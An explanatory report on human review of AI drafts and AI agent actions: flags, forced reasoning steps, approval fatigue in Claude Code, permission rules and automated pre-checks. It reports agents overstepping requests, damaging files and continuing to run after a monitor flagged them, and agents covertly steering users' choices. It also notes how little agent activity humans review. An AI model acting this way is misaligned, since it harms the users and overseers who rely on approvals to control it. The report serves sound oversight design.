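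A firm should be careful about displaying general accuracy rates like the one in the physician trial. A model's score on a public test may differ greatly from its accuracy on the firm's own documents, and a high rate could make reviewers check less. Lijo's AI reviewer looked up fewer figures when its instructions stated a low error rate, and people may do the same. If the firm displays a rate at all, it should be the error rate it has measured on similar outputs.

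The tool should also show what it has and hasn't checked. A line above the draft could read, "Figures compared with the annual report. Reasoning and news articles not checked." This would give reviewers an accurate reason to read the unflagged text, although none of these experiments tested such a line.

### Testing whether reviewers neglect unflagged errors

A firm can find out whether flags cause neglect with an experiment on copies of old drafts:

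1. Plant errors of several kinds, including omissions, and randomly choose half of them to receive a flag.
2. Put flags on some correct passages too, at about the rate the real tool does.
3. Give one group of reviewers the drafts with flags, and another group the same drafts without any.
4. Compare how often the two groups catch the errors that had no flag in either version.

If reviewers with flags catch fewer of the unflagged errors than reviewers without flags, the flags are drawing attention away from those errors. Comparing flagged with unflagged errors in the same draft would not show this, because reviewers could catch more of the flagged ones without neglecting the rest. Flags on correct passages show whether reviewers change text that was right, the underreliance that Bo and colleagues found.

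To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 25% in the share of unflagged errors caught, the test needs about 150 separate checks of unflagged errors in each group, spread over many errors and reviewers. A firm without the time for that can apply Sarti and colleagues' method to its editing records. The firm adds the tool's flags to drafts that people reviewed without flags, then compares how much reviewers changed the unflagged text in those drafts with how much they changed it when flags were shown. This requires no planted errors, but it measures how much reviewers edit rather than how many errors they catch.

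If reviewers do neglect unflagged text, the firm could hide the flags until reviewers have read the draft once. *Iffy-Or-Not* suggests a similar design that shows the highlights only after the reader reaches a summary at the end and asks for them. It also cautions that people who have already formed a view of a text can be slow to correct it, so the firm should run the same test on the delayed flags before adopting them.

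## Making the reviewer think before accepting

A reviewer can ignore a flag and approve the draft anyway. A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes this harder by requiring the user to reason about the task before going on. The idea came from medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative. Results in medicine were also mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses of practice cases, but training in forcing strategies did not.

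### How the steps should work

A firm can add the extra step before the reviewer sees the AI's answer. An analyst might have to write down last year's revenue and the main facts about the company from the sources before seeing the draft. If the analyst has written €408 million and the draft has €480 million, the conflict is obvious. A lighter version hides the draft until the analyst asks for it, on the theory that people read something more carefully when they have chosen to see it. A timed delay shows the sources at once and the draft 30 seconds later, in the hope that the analyst will start forming an answer while waiting. All three methods should also weaken anchoring on the AI's answer.

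Other steps come after the reviewer has seen the output. The analyst might have to state an assumption behind the draft, such as that nothing in the recent news changes what the annual report shows. Stating it could lead the analyst to go back to the articles and notice the departing customer.

The approve button could also stay inactive until the analyst has written a reason for approving. The value of this step depends on which reasons the firm accepts, because an analyst can write "looks good" without checking anything but has to open page 42 to confirm that "revenue matches page 42". Le and Kunz came close to testing this step when they had some participants justify their decisions to a manager, but the same participants also received instructions to check more thoroughly.

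### The first experiment with AI advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI assistance. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much each would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, the AI suggested replacing the wrong ingredient because it failed to recognise the one with the most carbohydrates.

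Each of the 199 participants used two of six designs. One had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when that was low. In the other three, people had to click to see the suggestion, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove and how often they followed the AI when it was wrong.

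| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forced step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forced steps cut overreliance by 16 points and more than tripled the share of right answers. But people with no AI still did far better on those questions, so the steps undid less than half the harm from bad suggestions.

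The steps also brought no significant improvement overall. A 19-point gain on a quarter of the questions should have raised the total by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only 1. By a rough calculation, when the AI was right, people with a forced step chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. That gap could be due to chance, but it suggests that the steps made people doubt good suggestions as well as bad ones. The three steps did not differ significantly, perhaps because the experiment was too small to rank them.

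Participants rated the designs with forced steps as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They trusted and liked these designs slightly less, though not significantly, and found the task no more difficult.

Buçinca and colleagues then checked whether the steps helped everyone equally. They split participants into two halves by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forced steps raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and its best replacement) from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. Among the others, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helps people who like to think. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the two halves gained about equally on the simpler measure in the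 table. People high in need for cognition went from 8% to 29%, and the others from 9% to 26%.

People who enjoy thinking were also the ones who disliked the steps. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their liking from 3.75 to 3.44, while the others' ratings did not change significantly. A firm may therefore hear the most complaints from reviewers who benefit from the steps at least as much as anyone else.

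Forced steps do not always reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Thinking harder may have helped less here because participants could not check whether a patient would become violent, whereas people in the meal task could look at the photograph again and see the rice.

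### Questioning the AI's plan

Many AI tools now write a plan before they start a longer piece of work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people judge the result. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had produced in advance. Three of the plans contained a deliberate fault (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

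Participants rated how ready the work was, completed one of four versions of the next screen, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it:

- In the Assumptions version (45 people), they picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed, choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
- In the WhatIf version (50 people), they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
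- In the Both version (59 people), they answered the Assumptions questions and then the WhatIf questions.
- In the None version (60 people), they clicked "Proceed".

Ghosh and colleagues counted people as overreliant if their feedback accepted faulty work. Overreliance was least common in the Assumptions group and most common in the WhatIf group, a significant difference (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size, a Cramér's V of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points between the two groups. The Assumptions group was also more accurate than the WhatIf group at judging whether the work contained a fault (p = 0.04).

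But no group relied on faulty work significantly less than the people who just clicked "Proceed". So although the main result supports asking about assumptions rather than about what might go wrong, it doesn't establish that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

The finding that the Assumptions questions added no mental load comes from participants' own ratings. After each task, they scored mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 1 to 5, and the averages did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39). When asked about the step itself, they found Assumptions less demanding than Both. With about 50 people per group, the study could have missed a small increase in load.

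An appendix to the paper also contradicts the main text. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it reverses the order of the four conditions, with accuracy at 33% for Assumptions, 42% for Both, 52% for None and 58% for WhatIf. The most likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted wrong judgements instead of right ones. That error would also explain why, in the same analysis, people appear to do better on faulty work than on sound work, and open-minded people look less accurate. If the coding is backwards, adjusted accuracy was 67% with Assumptions and 48% with None, which would be a large benefit. Until someone confirms that, the Assumptions questions are a promising idea for a firm to test on its own reviewers.

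Participants were poor judges of what worked. They rated the two sets of questions together (Both) as significantly more helpful than either set alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the questions might help. People who had barely looked at the source material often went back to it to answer them. One participant, unsure where to start checking, returned to a step of the plan and realised that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information that nobody had given it.

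### Writing first and unlocking the AI later

A forced step can also come before the AI writes anything. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had 398 people write a short essay on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. Participants then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. Participants could consult the sources while judging but had no AI help.

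The four groups had different help while writing the essay. The Human-Only group had no AI, and the Standard Chatbot group had a chatbot that would write text from the start. The Engage-to-Unlock group began with an assistant that coached them but would not write for them. Text generation became available once a language model detected a position and at least one supporting point in their essay.

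The Time-Matched Unlock group was meant to separate the effect of engagement from the effect of waiting. If someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group unlocks text generation after eight minutes and later judges the passages well, working out a position may have helped, but so may the time without AI text, however they spent it. Each person in the Time-Matched group therefore had the same coaching assistant and unlocking time as someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of their own progress. Of the 60 who received the unlock before submitting, 38 had not yet written a position and a supporting point, and 16 of those had written nothing.

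The table gives average times in minutes. The detection rates follow from the published counts.

| | Writing | Judging | Total | Flawed passages detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-Only | 22.6 | 21.0 | 43.6 | 45% |
| Standard Chatbot | 23.3 | 22.2 | 45.5 | 49% |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 28.0 | 17.4 | 45.4 | 49% |
| Time-Matched Unlock | 27.6 | 20.3 | 47.9 | 53% |

People in the Engage-to-Unlock group judged faster but detected the same share of flawed passages as the Standard Chatbot group. Accuracy over all eight passages ranged from 61.6% to 66.4% across the four groups, with no significant differences.

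They did not save time overall either. They judged the eight passages of about 150 words five minutes faster, but they had already spent five minutes writing. A reviewer who judges many more outputs based on the same sources might save time, but the experiment did not test that.

People in the Engage-to-Unlock group may have better understood the flaws they detected. They correctly classified 90% of those flaws as errors of evidence or of reasoning, compared with 78% in the Standard Chatbot group. Knowing the type of error could help a reviewer fix it, but the Engage-to-Unlock group still missed half of the flaws.

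The comparison with the Time-Matched group is weaker than planned. Su and colleagues recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a timer fault meant that 14 of its 94 members never received their unlock. The comparison with the Standard Chatbot group was randomized, but it can't separate the effect of the lock from that of the coach, which only the Engage-to-Unlock group had. That group sent 81% of its prompts to the coach, and fewer than half of those who unlocked text generation used it, so the coaching may have mattered as much as the lock.

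### Delays and hard-to-read fonts

A plain delay is easy to build and has some support. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a 30-second wait did not do significantly worse than making people answer first. But the wait came before the AI's suggestion appeared, when people could already see the meal in question and think about it. A countdown on the approve button, after the reviewer has read the draft, gives no time to think before seeing the AI's answer. In visual search, forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets.

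A delay may also backfire on someone who is already rushed. Su and colleagues cite a study in which early access to AI helped people's critical thinking when they were short of time but could harm it when they had enough. Even a thirty-second wait adds up to 83 hours a year if it applies to each of 10,000 outputs, but to about four hours if it applies only to the riskiest 500.

Hard-to-read fonts have a worse record. The idea became popular after an experiment in which Adam Alter and colleagues gave students puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, students had to work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. 65% of students got all the puzzles right when the font was hard to read, compared with 10% when it was clear. Later experiments failed to reproduce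 the effect. *The study that just won't die* (Collins, 2025) criticises a *Harvard Business Review* article for still recommending such fonts to help people find errors in AI transcriptions.

Unless a firm's own test shows otherwise, there is little reason to expect a hard-to-read font to help reviewers catch errors. The idea has some support. In the experiment that Cox and colleagues describe, people copied numbers more accurately from less legible type, and checking a transcript is closer to copying than to solving a puzzle. But that was one small result, and a hard-to-read font puts an extra burden on reviewers with poor eyesight.

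### Annoyance, lost time and other objections

The psychologist Giuseppe Riva says in *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, that professionals in fields such as healthcare and law may accept friction, but that people usually abandon systems that demand mental effort for routine decisions. If a step is compulsory, employees can still look for ways around it.

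The recent experiments give less reason to worry that friction will annoy people. The Engage-to-Unlock group reported more effort than people with a standard chatbot (5.15 out of 7 compared with 4.47), but not significantly more frustration or disruption. Only one of Ghosh and colleagues' 12 interviewees preferred to have no questions, although two would have left them out of everyday tools. But these sessions lasted only about an hour, so they didn't test how people react to answering the same question hundreds of times.

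Whether the lost time is worth it depends on the output. Suppose 2% of client profiles contain an error that would cost €5,000. A five-minute step at €60 an hour costs €5 per profile, so it saves money if it raises the detection rate by more than 5 percentage points. For internal notes with the same error rate but a cost of €40 per error, the step would lose money even if reviewers caught every error.

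Time spent thinking may also preserve reviewers' skills. The MIT News article *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a study of 67 people who judged news items with a chatbot's help over four weeks. By the end, their accuracy without the chatbot had fallen by 15 percentage points. People tended to judge better on their own later after conversations in which the AI asked guiding questions, though these could slow them down at first. The study was small and this link is only a correlation, but a firm that measures only minutes per document would miss any such benefit.

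A more serious objection is that reviewers will come to answer by rote, as happened with the readings in Bainbridge's log. Ghosh and colleagues found that people answered more of the Assumptions questions than they had to, which suggests real interest, but those people could earn a bonus for good feedback. A busy reviewer may learn which option leads to the next screen fastest, or have a chatbot write the reason for approval. Asking for the source page and the figure printed there makes this harder, because the answer differs between documents. A firm can also compare reviewers' answers on drafts with planted errors and on clean ones. If the answers look the same, reviewers are answering by rote.

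Forced steps can also lead people to reject correct output. If 2% of 10,000 outputs were wrong and reviewers responded as people apparently did in the meal task, they would correct about 38 more of the wrong outputs but reject about 490 more correct ones, or about 13 for each extra error caught. Checking 13 false alarms at ten minutes each costs about €130, which is worth paying to stop a €5,000 error but not a €40 one. This estimate assumes that the reviewer looks up the answer and leaves the correct output alone. In the meal task, people who rejected a good suggestion usually ended up with a worse answer. Ghosh and colleagues did not see this increase in false alarms, since people who answered the Assumptions questions rejected sound work least often, though the differences were not significant.

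### Choosing between a forced step and a flag

A tool that can show the evidence for its suggestions should show all of it. In an experiment described in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts with the help of AI suggestions. Some saw a full explanation of each suggestion, some saw a partial one that left them to work out the rest, and some saw none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The result was the same when 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network.

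This favours flags wherever a tool can find the problem. A forced step is more useful for problems the tool can't find, because it makes the reviewer search without being told where to look. The table applies this to some common situations, but it rests partly on inference because none of these experiments compared a forced step with a flag on the same documents.

| Situation | What to use |
| --- | --- |
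| The tool can find a source that contradicts the draft | A flag that quotes the source |
| The likely fault is an omission or a wrong approach | A question about assumptions, or a list of required contents to fill in from the sources |
| The reviewer can answer the main question alone in a few minutes | The reviewer's own answer, written before the draft appears |
| The reviewer lacks the knowledge to answer it | A more expert reviewer |
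| There are many outputs and errors are cheap to fix | A few flags, or no friction |
| An error would do serious or irreversible harm | A forced step every time, with flags shown afterwards |

The tool can also force a step only when it flags a problem. If the revenue in a client profile conflicts with the annual report, the tool can keep the approve button inactive until the analyst enters the figure from the report. Most profiles would still go through without delay. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the most effective steps for the small fraction of decisions that would benefit most. The steps could also depend on the reviewer. Communications of the ACM reports that the Harvard group built a system that asks probing questions to gauge how much someone relies on the AI, and intervenes more when needed.

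A firm can choose between flags and a forced step for its own work by testing reviewers on drafts with each and on drafts with neither. It can then repeat the test after a few months of normal use, because reviewers may come to answer out of habit a question that at first made them think.

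## Approving the actions of AI agents and staying alert over time

Suppose the consulting firm replaces its drafting tool with an AI agent. The agent searches the firm's files, downloads the annual report, writes the profile, updates the client database and emails the result. Along the way, it asks the analyst to approve single commands, a plan for the whole job, or a batch of finished changes. Each approval lets the agent act or put its changes into effect, so a mistake can do harm before anyone has read the profile.

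The agent also works faster than the analyst can follow, and its requests can be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the request gave the user too little information (a few reports involved both). Requests usually show a command but not its effect, so someone who approves a setup script may not know what it will change.

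Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 and surveyed 115 software practitioners who use agents. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected. Another said there was "no way" to go through all the requests.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many requests. The best data on it come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which traditionally asked permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

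A high acceptance rate does not by itself prove careless review. If 3% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer accepts 97%. If 10% deserve refusal, reviewers who accept 97% miss at least seven in ten of the bad requests. If only 1% deserve refusal, at least two-thirds of those reviewers' refusals are mistakes. Nobody knows how many requests were bad, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show which case applies.

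Users who accept every request are still reviewing the agent's work if they stop it when something looks wrong. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, though The Decoder describes the increase as small.

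Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. A plan is easier to understand than a command, but rejecting one may only mean that the user prefers another approach, so neither the 39% nor the 3% measures how often users catch errors.

Anthropic had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

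This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the acceptance rate, though 13.6% probably understates how often programmers would catch such a command in their own work, because the testers were in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Those who saw 50 requests may also have differed from those who saw few, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and it gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the check in this experiment.

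People's own accounts of how they review requests are more favorable. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Still, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

### How much agent activity people review

Agents at the companies that build them now do so much that people can read almost none of it. Pistillo and colleagues infer that human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. For OpenAI, they rely on the company's own reporting, which implies that 0.001 to 0.01% of internal coding sessions went to a person for review.

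For Anthropic, they had to work out the total:

1. AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) a week.
2. That is one or two in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.
3. People review about 50 of them, which is 0.00005 to 0.0001%.

The calculation counts only dedicated safety review, so it leaves out engineers who read an agent's code before using it or stop an agent that has misunderstood a task. The Anthropic figures also cover only the company's most-used internal platform. The percentage of transcripts read does not measure their importance, since most of the unread ones may record harmless work. Because the monitors determine which transcripts people see, the more useful measure is how many planted flaws get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

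The reviewers have little spare capacity. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take almost two years to clear at 50 a week, though a company would presumably speed up in an emergency. Starting a review quickly also doesn't guarantee that the agent will be stopped quickly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

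### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is more than a shortage of reviewers, because "oversight degrades the overseer." As in Bainbridge's irony of automation, people who let an agent do the work get less practice at looking for evidence and judging results, and they lose track of what the agent is doing.

They add that the AI could get worse too, because developers train and evaluate models partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training could reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careless approval easier.

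Researchers have tested parts of this argument. In Anthropic's test, people caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. In the four-week news study, people became less accurate without their chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but brain connectivity is very different from the ability to spot a dangerous command.

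The claim that months of supervising agents will erode a professional's judgement is still an inference. Much of the evidence comes from people who used AI for their own tasks, along with interviews and personal accounts from developers who supervise coding agents. A drop within one session could be ordinary tiredness that goes away after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training as a hypothesis.

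One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The shift from approving actions to interrupting them suggests that some adaptation is happening, but not that it makes people better at catching errors.

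Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that users seldom study explanations closely and that no interface can fix exhaustion or a lack of expertise. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) offers some support for both sides. Its 12 participants found errors faster with an improved display of an agent's steps, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

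The last objection is that AI developers will make agents so reliable that they won't need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. If training on human approval depends on people's good judgement, it can't remove the need for that judgement.

Anthropic's figures are harder for Mitchell and colleagues to answer. If a person catches 14% of dangerous commands and an automated check catches 89%, there is little reason to keep asking the person about every routine command. Mitchell and colleagues themselves include automated checks among their remedies, but which decisions a person should keep is still in dispute.

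### Limits, approvals, batches and pre-checks

A firm can start by deciding what the agent may do without asking. As Anthropic described it in March, Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read and search files freely. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder, because software there records each change and can undo it. An automated check reviews all other actions, including commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. The consulting firm could likewise let its agent read public filings and edit drafts in one folder, but give it no access to payroll.

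These limits work only if they decide whether an action is allowed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day, in a session of about 11 minutes. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve every action, and another decided only on those that an AI model referred to them. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

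| | Approved every action | AI model chose what to ask | Wrote their own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent, including writing rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they usually approved the action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, they had personally approved 133. Yan's experiment can't show why they approved more than the other groups. The difference in blocking between them and the group with the AI model was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants also risked no real money or data.

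The experiment suggests that a firm should use "ask" sparingly. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without stopping any requested one, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. They could not have known this when they chose, but a firm can often find out which setting suits its agent by watching it work for a month.

An agent should ask for approval mainly before actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing a client, paying an invoice or permanently deleting a record. The request should state the effect in plain words: "Send this profile to three people at the client. You cannot recall it." For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, with the option to undo afterwards. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise the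 agent may propose another version of the same idea, which the user then has to read.

Batch review suits reversible work. The agent finishes a set of related changes, such as 40 updates to the client database, and shows them together as a list of old and new values. The analyst can notice that all 40 use the wrong year, which would be easy to miss in 40 separate requests. The batch should be small enough to read, and it must not take effect until the analyst approves it, unless every change is easy to undo. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

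When a person approves a plan or a batch of actions, the agent still controls what they see. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which each person's AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. For an important decision, the analyst should therefore write down a preferred option before reading the agent's recommendation.

Automated pre-checks can handle the volume, but they also make mistakes. In the two-stage check Anthropic described in March, a fast filter wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower model then rechecked the actions the filter had stopped. The second stage reduced false blocks to 0.4%, but the check as a whole missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 28%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check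 detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user.

In May and June, Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had not been randomly assigned to a mode, so riskier work may account for some of the gap. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

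### Replacing 200 requests with 10

Suppose an analyst gets 200 requests a day and spends ten seconds on each, or 33 minutes in total. The firm decides that only 10 are consequential, using the same estimates of error, harm and detection that it uses for documents. The analyst now spends three minutes on each of those, and an automated check handles the other 190.

Assume that 40 of the 20,000 actions over 100 working days would do harm, 30 of them among the consequential ones. Assume also that the analyst used to catch 10% of harmful actions but catches 60% with more time and fewer requests, and that the automated check catches 80% of those it screens. A firm would have to measure its own rates.

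| | 1,000 consequential actions | 19,000 other actions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Caught when the analyst reviews all | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Caught under the new arrangement | 18 | 8 | 26 |

Escaped errors fall from 36 to 14, and the analyst spends slightly less time. Harmful requests also make up 3% of those the analyst sees, instead of 0.2%, which should help with attention. At Anthropic's false-block rate of 0.4%, the check would wrongly stop about four harmless actions a week, though the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

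The risk moves to the other 190 actions, which nobody sees any more. If the firm has put an action in the wrong group, or the check can't detect a certain kind of error, the same error can get through every day, whereas a tired reviewer might have noticed it once. For example, the firm might class edits to contact details as minor, and the agent might then overwrite a client's email address with a wrong one. The next profile the analyst approves sending to "the client" would then go to a stranger.

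Even without an automated check, the new arrangement would catch more errors than the old one if at least 7 of the 40 harmful actions were among the consequential ones. But this comparison treats every error as equally harmful. The firm should therefore keep a record of the 190 actions, make them reversible where it can, and plant harmless test cases among them to see what the check misses. It should also sort actions again whenever the agent gets a new tool or a new kind of work.

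### Keeping reviewers alert

Hospitals had this problem before AI agents existed. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions, and doctors who see many irrelevant warnings can start dismissing them unread, which is called alert fatigue. One of the warning signs Mitchell and colleagues list, a change in how often people override the system as they tire, comes from a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues of workload, complexity and repeated alerts in clinical software. The parallel supports cutting repetitive requests, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for agents, because a tired analyst grants permission rather than ignoring a warning as a tired doctor does.

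Another warning sign is review time that falls while the approval rate stays the same. If an analyst took 40 seconds per request in January and takes 12 in June, still approving 97%, attention may have slipped. It may also have slipped if complex requests take no longer to review than simple ones, or if the reviewer no longer opens the supporting documents. None of these signs is proof, because the analyst may have learned where to look or the agent may have improved. The firm should check with planted errors before it blames anyone.

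Mitchell and colleagues also list changes to how a firm organises the work. Most come from research on other kinds of automation, and the case for using them with agents rests on analogy:

- **Breaks and shifts.** Anthropic's testers caught very little after 50 requests, so a firm could try a break or a change of reviewer well before that point. The test did not measure whether a break restores attention.
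- **Rotation.** Reviewers move between approving an agent's work and other tasks, including the same task without AI.
- **Unaided practice.** An analyst might write one profile in ten from scratch. This keeps up the knowledge needed to notice an omission, and gives the firm something to compare with the agent's work.
- **Separate roles.** The person who approves an action should not gain from its going ahead. An analyst with a client waiting has a reason to approve the email, so a colleague without that deadline should approve it when a mistake would be serious.

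Rotation and unaided practice use up some of the time that the agent saves. If writing a profile takes three hours and reviewing one takes half an hour, writing one in ten unaided adds two and a half hours per ten profiles. The extra time is easier to justify where the firm would need people to take over if the agent failed.

A firm should also remove friction that no longer helps, since useless approval requests use up attention that reviewers need for useful ones. An approval step is redundant once the software makes the dangerous action impossible. The firm can drop any other step if reviewers catch about as many planted errors without it, provided the test is large enough to detect a difference that matters. A log of 500 approvals without an objection is not enough evidence to drop a step, because reviewers who weren't paying attention could have produced the same log.

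The firm should drop steps that guard irreversible actions only when something better has replaced them. It could give every other new step an end date, perhaps six months away, after which the step lapses unless someone can show that it still catches errors.
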